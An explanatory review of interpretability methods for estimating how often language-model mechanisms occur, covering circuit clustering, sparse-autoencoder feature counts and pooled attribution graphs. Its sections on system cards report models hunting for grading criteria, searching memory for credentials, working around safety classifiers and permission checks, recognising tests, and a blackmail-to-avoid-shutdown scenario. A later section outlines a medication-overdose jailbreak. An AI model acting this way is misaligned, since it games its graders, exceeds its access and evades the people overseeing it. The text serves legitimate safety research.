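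ACC++ traces a whole circuit by starting from the components that directly raise the score of the right answer. It finds the signals behind each of their attention decisions, moves to the heads that sent those signals, and repeats until there is no attention left to explain. Its indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 Small average 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 nodes and 639 edges for an earlier version of the method.

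This fills the gap left by frozen attention patterns. However, ACC++ can show that an MLP sent a signal but not what caused it to. The stopping rule also concerns attention, which can change without changing the answer. Franco and colleagues tested whether the signals affect the answer by removing some of them on the indirect-object task. This often had a measurable effect on performance, while removing random signals had a much weaker one.

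Both methods can trace any prompt, but Franco and colleagues used prompts built from templates when they studied groups. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) extracts circuits for individual questions from standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a circuit with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered on average about 60% of the model's performance on a question.

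### Circuit families in 3,000 prompts

Franco and colleagues then asked whether prompts for one narrow task produce one family of circuits or several. They wrote indirect-object prompts in 15 wordings and two name orders, with 100 prompts for each combination. In the ABBA order, the recipient comes first ("Mary and John", then "John gave"). In the BABA order, the giver comes first ("John and Mary", then "John gave").

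They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly and recorded it as a set of edges, each labelled with its channel. The distance between two circuits was one minus their Jaccard index. A clustering algorithm then built a tree by repeatedly merging the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. They cut the tree at a chosen height to get families of circuits.

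GPT-2 Small had one ABBA family and one BABA family, with no clear subdivision by wording. Pythia-160M had a larger number of small families that followed the wording. Gemma-2 2B's prompts did not clearly separate by either the ABBA/BABA pattern or the wording. The groupings differed even though all three models perform the same task, so a researcher could not have worked out from the task's definition which prompts to group together.

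Franco and colleagues represent each family by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. The method found this circuit on a single prompt, so it can't combine edges from different prompts as an average could. In GPT-2 Small, the ABBA and BABA representatives shared many signals, but a head that copies the recipient's name to the output received very different ones. On BABA prompts, four earlier heads marked the recipient as the second item in a pair. That cue is useless on ABBA prompts, where the recipient comes first, and there the copying head received more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

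Circuits within a family also vary widely. In GPT-2 Small, the average distance between two ABBA circuits was 98% of the average distance between any two circuits in the dataset, and for BABA circuits it was 96%. With equal numbers of each, this implies that circuits from different name orders are on average only about 6% farther apart than circuits from the same order. The algorithm can detect this difference, but it is small compared with the variation among prompts of the same kind. Circuits for a single wording were somewhat closer together in Pythia, at 78–92% of the overall average distance, and in Gemma they were at 94–99%.

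The number of families depends on how finely researchers describe each circuit and how high they cut the clustering tree. When Franco and colleagues recorded only which components each circuit contained, the families overlapped more. Adding the edges made the families more distinct, and adding the channels increased the separation further. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese separated first by name order and then, less cleanly, by language. A high cut gives two families, and a low one could give as many as eight.

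Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a similar trade-off across tasks. Circuits made of whole components were highly consistent within most tasks, but ablating another task's circuit hurt accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were more specific to their tasks but far less consistent within them. Describing circuits coarsely, as whole components, can therefore merge mechanisms from different tasks, and describing them neuron by neuron can make a single mechanism look like many.

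### DCD-Cluster

Rai and colleagues put their proposal to group prompts before averaging into practice with a method called DCD-Cluster:

1. Use EAP-IG to score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. Mark those edges 1 and the rest 0. If four edges score 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5, the first three get a 1.
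3. Compress each prompt's list, which has about a million entries for Llama-3.1-8B, to 20 numbers. This step uses principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the prompts differ most.
4. Divide the prompts into K groups with k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each prompt to the nearest group centre and recalculating the centres.
5. Average the edge scores within each group and extract one circuit per group.

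The method does not use information about which task or variant a prompt belongs to. Step 2 also discards most of the information about strength, since it assigns a 1 both to an edge that dominates the output and to one that is barely strong enough to be kept. This makes the result better suited to counting prompts than an average score is, although which edges are kept still depends on their relative strength.

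Rai and colleagues use the gap statistic to choose the number of groups, K, on mixtures of tasks. The statistic compares how tight the groups are with how tight k-means groups would be in random points with no real clusters. The researchers treat the resulting groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested by checking which prompts each group's circuit explains.

### Does it beat a random split?

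Circuits extracted from different parts of any dataset will differ a little. Rai and colleagues therefore also divided the same prompts at random into the same number of groups, of the same sizes, and extracted a circuit from each.

DCD-Cluster easily beat this control when the dataset mixed different tasks. It produced seven groups each in GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-7B and eleven in Llama-3.1-8B, and every group contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 Small, the dataset combined indirect-object prompts with sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list of names. Circuits from the sequence-completion groups were highly faithful on their own task and scored near zero on almost all indirect-object prompts, and the reverse held for circuits from the indirect-object groups. The random groups mixed both tasks, and their circuits were faithful on both.

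Even this clean separation would not give a correct count of mechanisms on its own. GPT-2's seven groups covered two tasks. Three groups contained sequence-completion prompts, each mixing different pattern lengths. The other four contained indirect-object prompts. Two of those four used letters in place of names ("Person X"), but only one of the two had a circuit that was most faithful on such prompts. Treating every group as a separate mechanism would probably split some mechanisms across groups and understate their rates.

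Variants of a single task were much harder to separate. Rai and colleagues had compared 136 pairs of variants, such as prompts with names and prompts with letters, by testing each variant's circuit on the other. In seven pairs, neither circuit transferred to the other variant. DCD-Cluster did well on these pairs, which give the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. It put all of the indirect-object prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment.

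The circuits from those groups gave weaker results. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed the same pattern less clearly. Random splits produced a boundary between variants in two of the seven. On the other 129 pairs, where at least one circuit transferred, DCD-Cluster's circuits were not consistently more structured than those from random splits.

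DCD-Cluster can also separate prompts whose circuits are nearly interchangeable. In Llama-3.1-8B, it put sums written in symbols ("10 + 50 =") and sums written in words into separate groups, with no errors. Yet each format's circuit had a faithfulness of at least 0.90 on the other format. The groups may reflect how the model processes the two formats more than how it adds. Different circuits need not mean different mechanisms, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports high transfer between circuits found on words of different frequencies.

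### When is a group's share a prevalence?

Even if every group corresponds to one mechanism, a group's share of the dataset estimates prevalence only for that dataset's mix of prompts. GPT-2's ABBA and BABA families each contain about half of the circuits because Franco and colleagues wrote half of the prompts in each order.

The share of group g is a weighted sum over the variants v in the dataset:

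share(g) = Σ w(v) · r(g, v)

Here w(v) is the fraction of prompts that belong to variant v, and r(g, v) is the fraction of that variant's prompts that fall into group g. Suppose a group contains 90% of ABBA prompts and 10% of BABA prompts. In a balanced dataset, the group's share is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. If 20% of the prompts in the target population are ABBA, the group's share there is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%.

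The rates within each variant are therefore more useful than the overall group sizes, because researchers can reweight them once they know how common each variant is. Reweighting works only if the template prompts behave like real prompts of the same variant, and it can't account for wordings that none of the templates cover.

Franco and colleagues trace only the prompts that the model answers correctly, which changes the mix of prompts again. The average circuit sizes they report for Pythia-160M imply that only about 41% of its traced prompts were ABBA, compared with half of the sampled prompts. Even if Pythia answered every BABA prompt correctly, it must have failed on at least about 31% of the ABBA prompts, or 16% of the full 3,000. A family that contained exactly the ABBA prompts would have a share of 41% among correct answers and 50% among all prompts. A mechanism that produces only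 wrong answers would not appear at all. The restriction makes sense for explaining how a model succeeds at a task, but someone studying failures would need to trace the excluded prompts.

Choosing the number of groups, K, is an even larger problem for estimating a rate. With K set to 2, k-means returns two groups even if every prompt uses the same mechanism. When Rai and colleagues used the gap statistic to choose K for datasets with two or three variants of a task, the median was 10 groups. The average group then holds 10% of the prompts, compared with 33–50% if there is one group per variant.

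For their tests within a task, they therefore set K to the known number of variants. They acknowledge that this uses information a researcher wouldn't normally have, and call automatic selection an open problem. The comparison with random splits is still fair because both used the same K. But the test can't show that the method would find the right number of groups, or the right shares, on an unlabelled dataset. The choice of clustering algorithm also matters. On one mixture of six kinds of indirect-object prompt in Qwen2.5-7B, four versions of the procedure produced 7, 6, 5 and 3 groups.

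To estimate a rate in a new population, researchers would also need a rule for assigning new prompts to the existing families, which Rai and colleagues leave for future work. One option is to trace each new prompt and assign it to the family with the nearest representative circuit. But the two families in GPT-2 Small are so close together that this rule could easily misclassify many prompts.

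## Counting how often features are active

To count how often a feature is active, researchers pick one that represents a step of a mechanism, such as the Texas feature in the Dallas example, run the model on a large sample of text, and record where the feature is active. Unlike grouping circuits, this doesn't require a trace for every prompt or a rule for deciding which traces belong together. If the feature is active exactly when the model uses the mechanism, the share of prompts in which it is active equals the mechanism's prevalence.

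This method takes little compute because the model processes each text only once, and a small auxiliary network then computes the activations of thousands of features at every token. Researchers don't have to build a graph or write corrupted prompts, so they can count over real conversations and training runs instead of templates.

### What counts as active

The features usually come from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). It computes a list of feature activations z as a transcoder does, but uses them to reconstruct its input activation vector instead of predicting an MLP's output.

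The *activation frequency* of feature i is the share of N sampled tokens on which its activation exceeds a threshold τ:

frequency_i(τ) = (number of tokens with z_i > τ) / N

Suppose a feature's activation is above 0 on 1,000 of a million tokens, above 1 on 200 of them, and above 5 on 20. Its frequency is then 0.1%, 0.02% or 0.002%, depending on whether the threshold τ is 0, 1 or 5.

Most researchers set τ to zero, but zero isn't a neutral choice either. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses a TopK SAE, which keeps the 64 largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. The average frequency across its 16,384 features is therefore 64/16,384, or about 0.39%, for any text. Keeping 128 activations would double it. Because a feature's count depends on how many other features were more active at the same token, only differences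 between features or between texts are informative about the model.

### Tokens, turns and transcripts

Suppose a feature has a 0.1% chance of being active on each token, independently of the other tokens. The probability that it is active at least once in a text of n tokens is 1 − 0.999^n.

| Counting unit | Tokens | Share of units in which the feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 0.1% |
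| Turn in a conversation | 200 | 18% |
| Long transcript | 5,000 | 99.3% |

All three rates are correct, so "the feature is active 0.1% of the time" and "the feature is active in nearly every transcript" can describe the same data.

Real activations tend to cluster, which lowers the share of long texts in which a feature appears. If a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, in runs of 20, a 5,000-token transcript contains 0.25 runs on average, and the feature appears in about 22% of transcripts. A researcher can't convert one rate into another without knowing how activations cluster. The same token frequency of 0.1% is compatible with a transcript rate of 0.1%, if the feature is active on every token of one transcript in a thousand, or 100%, if every transcript has five active tokens.

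*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages a model's activation vectors over each whole turn and trains an SAE on the averages. Each turn then has about 128 active features, regardless of its length. In one turn, the model wrongly gave 95 as the largest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the strongest features of an ordinary SAE, summed over the turn, concerned only digits and arithmetic.

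Averaging also loses information. Der and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a turn's features and asked it to pick the turn out of ten candidates. It succeeded 95% of the time with the features that had the highest activation at any single token, and 74% of the time with those that had the highest average activation over the turn. In a separate comparison, the turn-averaged features were judged the more complete description of the turn 88% of the time. So the maximum suits a mechanism that operates at one or two tokens, such as recalling a state, and the average suits a property of the whole response, such as its tone.

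### Anthropic's scan of training transcripts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how researchers monitored features while training this frontier model. They listed concepts of concern, such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the task), and used contrasting pairs of texts to find SAE features for each concept. They periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and recorded each feature's maximum activation in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if that maximum reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

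Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The team dropped clusters in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and manually reviewed the most concerning of the rest. In one of these transcripts, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied some instead, and a feature for guilt was active as it did so.

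This is a sensible way to find cases, but the choice of percentile largely determines what share of transcripts is flagged. If the calibration set resembles the new transcripts, each feature flags about 1% of them, whether the model manipulates people in a fifth of transcripts or in none. If 50 features flag independently, about 40% of transcripts (1 − 0.99^50) receive at least one flag.

The true rate can be far below 1%. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in internal use, but in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a feature flagged 1% of those completions, at least 99% of the flagged completions would not contain this behavior.

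The same pipeline could also track changes during training and set a lower limit on how often the behaviour occurs. If 3% of transcripts from later in training exceeded the original cutoff, strong activations would have become about three times as common. If reviewers confirmed 30 of the 100 flagged transcripts in a set of 10,000, the behaviour would occur in at least 0.3% of the set. Estimating an upper limit would require reviewing a sample of the 9,900 unflagged transcripts as well.

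### How often models recognise a test

Anthropic does publish rates for *evaluation awareness*, signs that a model has recognised its situation as a test. To detect it in Mythos Preview, the team used an *activation verbalizer*, a copy of the model trained to describe a single activation vector. They applied it at the end of the marker that opens each of the model's turns and checked the descriptions for references to testing.

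In simulated audits, 7.6% of turns showed evaluation awareness, and in most of these the model didn't mention it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and counting them would raise the rate to 17.0%. The choice of unit affects the rate even more. Some unspoken awareness appeared in 28.7% of the separate conversations within the audits and in a majority of full investigations. Anthropic thinks that debriefing conversations, which discuss the evaluation openly, may partly explain the rate for full investigations.

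As a control, the team checked about 2,700 turns from 465 transcripts of ordinary internal use of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Seven turns, or about 0.3%, showed awareness. This is strong evidence that the two settings differ, although Anthropic cautions that the false-alarm rate could be higher in real conversations with higher stakes. The team also built a second detector from the average difference between activations on prompts that mention a test and prompts that don't. It was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results, so the two could easily give different rates.

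*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how to train a verbalizer. A second copy of the model reconstructs the original activation from the verbalizer's description alone, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is better. The trained pairs recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

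*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of this work, gives rates for Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions showed evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of the time in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The model never voiced suspicion in the second test. The rate was below 1% in real conversations from users who had allowed training on their data.

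These are rates per transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample 50 random tokens from the model's responses, get a description for each, and count the transcript as aware if a grader marks at least one description as aware. The grader agreed with the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, but they call the one-description threshold arbitrary.

Suppose every token in the SWE-bench transcripts had the same independent chance p of an aware description. If 26% of transcripts had at least one aware description among 50 sampled tokens, then 1 − (1 − p)^50 = 0.26, and p would be about 0.6%. Sampling 10 tokens would give a rate of about 6%, and sampling 200 would give about 70%. Requiring two aware descriptions out of 50 would give less than 4%. But if a quarter of the transcripts were full of aware descriptions and the rest had none, all these rules would give a rate of about 25%. Publishing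 the number of aware tokens per transcript would show which case is closer to the truth.

The comparison with real use is also uncertain because it rests on only 50 Claude Code transcripts. The rule flagged 2 of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. In other tests, the measured rate behaved as expected. It rose when the researchers steered the model's activations towards evaluation awareness, fell when they steered away from it, and never rose when they made the prompts more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is suitable for comparing conditions but not for estimating an absolute rate, and their evidence supports this conclusion.

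Anthropic's later *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 extends this work to awareness of being graded. It reports that this awareness varied across subsets of coding environments, increased during training, and was lower in deployment. A summary of the card by Digital Applied (2026), a vendor, reports unspoken awareness in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of gaming the grader. A rate from that subset would be a poor estimate of the rate in deployment.

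### Active features may not be used

A feature can be active without affecting the output. This seems to be true of the planned-noun features in Hanna and Ameisen's prompts where "a" is correct. An active feature can also affect the output in opposite ways. In one transcript from an early version of Mythos Preview, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched a running program's memory for credentials it had no access to. Anthropic changed the strength of this feature and resampled the model's next actions.

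Suppressing the feature reduced the search, and the model used ordinary means for the task. Amplifying it also reduced the search, because the model more often refused and called the task unsafe. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad action more common, while a larger one triggered refusals. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and its wrongness. Counting transcripts in which the feature is active would therefore combine cases where it encourages the act with cases where it prevents the act.

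Researchers sometimes want to count the representation itself. To measure evaluation awareness, for example, they need to know how often a model represents its situation as a test, even if this doesn't change its response. That count is not enough to show that the model behaved well *because* it recognised the test.

If a mechanism can't operate without a certain feature, the number of prompts on which the feature is active could also serve as an upper bound on the number on which the model uses the mechanism. This holds only if the detector misses nothing. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured less awareness from activations than the model openly expressed. The 50 sampled tokens often didn't include the short passage in which the model voiced its suspicion, and even tokens next to that passage had descriptions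 that didn't mention it. Researchers could correct the count if they knew how often a detector misses cases and raises false alarms, but they can't check this because nobody can observe what a model privately represents.

Anthropic sometimes uses gradient-based attribution scores to estimate which active features influenced an output. Counting only features whose score passes a threshold would come closer to measuring use, but it would require a backward pass and another arbitrary cutoff.

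### A concept is not a mechanism

Even a perfectly accurate description of an activation covers only the information present at one point in the model, not how the model computed that information or what it did with it next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer a non-mechanistic method and warn that, because it is a full language model, it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It does invent details. For text about Korean historical records, it named a specific source that the text didn't include.

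The researchers' best reply is an experiment on a rhyming couplet. The verbalizer's description suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the first line. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time. This shows that the description captured something that causally affected the model's output on that prompt. To learn how often this is true of other descriptions, researchers would have to repeat the intervention on many prompts.

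### Wrong labels

An SAE feature needs a label before we can interpret a count of how often it is active, and the labels come from a small and unusual set of examples. Der and colleagues have a language model write each label from the 25 texts on which the feature is most active. With their settings, the average feature is active on about 6,200 of the 1.58 million turns in the training data. A label based on those 25 texts may not fit the thousands of weaker activations that make up nearly all of the count.

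Plausible labels are also easy to produce. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic labelling gave convincing descriptions of features from a transformer with random weights. The standard check has a language model predict, from the label alone, which new texts activate the feature. A high score supports the label, but it doesn't show that the feature tracks the model's own behavior. A feature for deception can respond to a novel about a swindler, which is why Anthropic had to remove clusters of fiction from its flagged transcripts. When a feature is used to estimate a rate, it would help to check its label against a random sample of its activations, including weak ones, and report the share that fit.

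### Would the same feature appear again?

SAE training starts from random numbers, and a different start can produce different features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. They counted two features as matching if the cosine similarity of their directions (1 if identical, 0 if perpendicular) was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

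The researchers argue that the unstable features do little harm. These features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them barely affected the SAE's reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency. As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so different seeds seem to divide that region into different features.

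That is more reassuring about what SAEs capture overall than about how often individual features are active. If a dataset has equal numbers of texts about red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, one SAE might learn four features for red, blue, square and circle, each active on 50% of the texts. Another might learn one feature for each combination, each active on 25%. Both could reconstruct every activation perfectly. If the directions for "red" and "square" are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between "red" and "red square" is 0.707, so they would count as a match despite a twofold difference in frequency. Counting the texts on which any red feature is active would give 50% for both SAEs. Groups of related features, like the supernodes in an attribution graph, may therefore be better units to count.

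The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes, but most features had no strict match in it. In one type of SAE, 2.2% of features had a strict match at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. In another type, the share rose from 28.4% to 47.3%.

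These percentages are lower than the 75% in GPT-2 partly because the criterion is stricter. A feature counted as matched only if its encoder direction (a row of W_enc) and its decoder direction (a column of W_dec) both paired it with the same reference feature, each with a similarity above 0.7. Weaker matches can be meaningless. The closest counterpart of one feature for medical words, particularly about cancer, was a feature for mathematical expressions and code. In a sample of medical records, these two features would be active at very different rates.

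Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility for any claim about individual features. For a rate, that means retraining the SAE, finding the feature again, and reporting how much the count changes. Gerasimov and colleagues offer a way to make this easier. They pooled features from many runs, built a new SAE from the most reproducible ones, and recovered nearly the same reconstruction quality after brief further training.

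### Controlling false discoveries

A researcher who searches thousands of features for one related to a behaviour will find some that seem related only by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) adapts a statistical method called knockoffs to limit these false matches. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small model, and recorded their activations on 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative.

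For each feature, the method generates an artificial copy with the same pattern of correlations but no additional information about the labels. A classifier then predicts the labels from the originals and copies together. Each feature's score W is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its copy's weight. A feature with no real connection to sentiment is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of strongly negative scores indicates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects features with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies:

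(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, which selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would raise the ratio above 0.1.

The target of 10% false discoveries is an average over repeated experiments, so the share in this list of 129 may be higher. Meeting the target also depends on how well the copies imitate the originals. Enkhbayar generates the copies from a bell-shaped distribution, although SAE activations are never negative and often exactly zero. A feature can also miss the cutoff because a similar feature gets most of the weight in the classifier, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of features are noise or spurious correlations goes too far.

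The method can help choose which features to count, but the counts still don't measure how often the model uses a mechanism. The ten highest-scoring features had activation rates from 5% to 74%, so a feature's relevance to sentiment is a poor guide to how often it is active. The labels describe the sentiment of the reviews, not the model's behavior, so a feature could predict them well even if Pythia never used it to choose a word.

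## Combining attribution graphs from many prompts

To count only the features that affected the output, researchers can build an attribution graph for every prompt and combine the graphs. The features that survive pruning contributed to the output, at least in the replacement model. For a group of features g:

rate(g) = (number of prompts on which g contributes more than τ) / (number of prompts traced)

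Here τ is the threshold a contribution must exceed to count. If the Texas features contribute more than τ on 40 of 1,000 prompts, their rate is 4%. Recognising the same group of features in every graph is the hard part, and most work on combining graphs is about how to do this.

### Matching nodes between graphs

A node in an attribution graph represents one feature at one token position. Dallas is the seventh word of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the first word of "Dallas is in a state whose capital is". The same Dallas feature therefore produces a different node in each graph, and a program that compared the graphs node by node would not match the two.

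Comparing features instead of nodes solves this only for prompts about the same place. Suppose a model recalls the state on all 50 prompts in a set, one for each US state. Each state's feature contributes on only one prompt, so its rate is 2%. The step "recall the state" has a rate of 100%, but researchers can calculate that only if they know that the Texas feature on one prompt does the same job as the California feature on another. A transcoder may also have several features for Texas, and different prompts about Texas may activate different ones.

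Small changes in wording can also change the model's computation. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added a single word to the end of test questions. Random words such as "banana" cut the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, from 24.4% to 15.7%. In the attribution graphs of three small models, influence moved from core reasoning nodes to nodes sensitive to the added word. The drop in accuracy may overstate the problem, because the models had to answer with one token. When they could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. Still, two graphs for the same question can differ because the model processed the wordings differently, and a good matching method should preserve that difference.

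### Pooling scores over phrasings

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, look for the features involved in a single fact. They edit the model's weights so that it gives a different answer, such as Rome instead of Paris for the location of the Eiffel Tower. They then build one attribution graph for the original model and one for the edited model, using the same transcoder. Each node gets a score:

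score = |δ| × |ΔI|

ΔI is the change in the node's influence on the model's answer, which is "Paris" before the edit and "Rome" after it. δ is the change in the node's activation divided by the larger of its two activations, so it equals 1 for a node active only after the edit and −1 for a node active only before it.

A companion tool combines the scores from several phrasings of the fact. Within each phrasing, it adds up a feature's scores over all token positions, so positions no longer have to match. It divides the total by the median for that phrasing, which puts the phrasings on a similar scale. It then pools the results Φ over m phrasings with a power mean:

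pooled score = [(Φ₁^ρ + ... + Φ_m^ρ) / m]^(1/ρ)

Friedman and Song use an exponent ρ of 1/2 to favor features that score across many phrasings, and 2 to favor features that score highly on a few. For example, a feature that scores 1 on each of four phrasings ranks above one that scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest when ρ is 1/2, but below it when ρ is 2.

| Feature | Scores | Ordinary mean | Breadth (ρ = 1/2) | Peak (ρ = 2) |
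|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Occasional | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |

For the occasional feature, the square roots of the scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and squaring it gives 0.25. With ρ = 2, the squares of the scores average 16/4 = 4, and the square root of that is 2. The two features have the same ordinary mean, but the steady one has the higher breadth score and the occasional one has the higher peak score.

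Neither pooled score is a rate, but together they contain information about one. If a feature scores s on a share p of the phrasings and 0 on the others, its breadth score is s × p² and its peak score is s × √p. Dividing one by the other removes s:

p = (breadth / peak)^(2/3)

For the occasional feature, this gives (0.25/2)^(2/3) = 0.25, which is correct. If the nonzero scores vary in size, the formula gives a lower bound on p. The tool also discards from the ranking any feature that becomes more active on some phrasings and less active on others, even if it changes in the same direction on nine phrasings out of ten.

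Friedman and Song released the pooling tool without evaluating it. It pools rephrasings of one fact, so a high breadth score doesn't show how often the feature matters for other facts. The scores also measure how much a feature changes under an edit, which may differ from how much it contributes in the unedited model. Over 500 edits, nodes that became active after the edit made up 94.4% of the graph. When the researchers kept only increases larger than 99% of the changes seen on control prompts about unedited facts, the share fell to 14.0%.

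Friedman and Song also counted how often features recurred across edits of 25 facts. One feature that promotes French tokens ranked near the top for four edits, all about French facts. Another ranked near the top for twelve unrelated edits, although the texts that activate it had no recognisable theme. It was active at the position where the editing method changes the model's computation, so they suspect that it tracks the edit itself. A simple count would have made this probable artefact look three times as common as the meaningful feature.

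### Grouping neurons by their inputs and effects

To recognise different units that have the same function, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares what activates them and what they affect. It uses the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as units, but the method also works with features. Each neuron gets two profiles on each prompt. Its *input attribution* estimates how much of its activation came from each token in the prompt, and its *output contribution* estimates how much it raised or lowered the score of each of the most likely next tokens.

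The method calculates the cosine similarity between two neurons' input profiles, a, and between their output profiles, b. It replaces negative values with zero and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

If two neurons respond to nearly the same tokens (a = 0.9) but have mostly different effects (b = 0.1), their similarity is 0.18/1.0 = 0.18, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.5. If their effects are opposite, the similarity is zero. This keeps neurons that promote an answer apart from neurons that suppress it. With 16 clusters on questions about state capitals, 0.1% of pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% when the researchers applied k-means directly to the profiles.

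The method compares neurons within each prompt and then averages over prompts, so token positions don't have to match between prompts. But the average covers only prompts on which both neurons remained after pruning. Two neurons that appeared together once, with a similarity of 0.9, get the same score as two that appeared together a hundred times with an average similarity of 0.9. If a Texas neuron and a California neuron never appear in the same graph, their similarity is zero, even though each supplies the intermediate state on its own prompts.

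Arora and colleagues set the number of clusters to 64 by hand, and the results include separate clusters labeled "Dallas Texas" and "Los Angeles California". To estimate how often the model recalls a state as a step toward naming its capital, a researcher would have to identify the clusters for all the states and count the prompts where the right state's cluster contributed.

The contribution also varies between prompts. Setting the "Dallas Texas" neurons to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. Setting the "Los Angeles California" neurons to zero left "Sacramento" at 89.1%. Only the Dallas prompt counts if the probability must fall by at least 20 percentage points, and neither prompt counts if the top answer must change.

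In a second experiment, which came closer to a study of many different prompts, Arora and colleagues traced more than 150 variants of a jailbreak and grouped the neurons into 20 clusters. In the jailbreak, a hurried user asks about five leftover pills, and the model sometimes recommends taking all of them. One cluster responded to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint, and its attribution on a variant correlated at 0.71 with how often that variant produced harmful advice. Doubling the cluster's activations on the original prompt raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 90%.

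We could use these data to calculate the share of variants on which each cluster contributes more than some threshold. But a cluster's contribution can be misleading about the direction of its effect. Another cluster, which the pipeline labelled "medication safety deflection", contributed more on variants that produced less harmful advice, with a correlation of −0.57. Removing it reduced harmful advice on the original prompt from 28% to zero, although the correlation suggested that harmful advice would become more common. Counting the prompts on which this cluster contributes therefore would not measure how often it makes the model safer.

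### Testing features on probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a few extra prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short probe prompts about them. Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles: responding to one specific word, responding to a family of related words, responding diffusely to a relationship, or promoting a word that is about to appear.

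The probes help because a feature's role is often unclear from one prompt. On the Dallas prompt, one feature was most active at "is". On the probes, it was active at "is", "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so it was named "Say (capital)" under the rules. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The method put 458 of the 1,182 features in Gemma-2-2B's Dallas graph into eight supernodes. Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can check why any feature was put in its group.

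Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by suppressing the features for one state, amplifying those for another, and checking whether the model named the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of the 2,450 ordered pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for features chosen only for their influence. For the 49 pairs with Texas as the second state, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and groups made by human annotators 38 times. Success varied widely on other two-step questions, from 77.8% for book authors to 18.9% for painters' first names.

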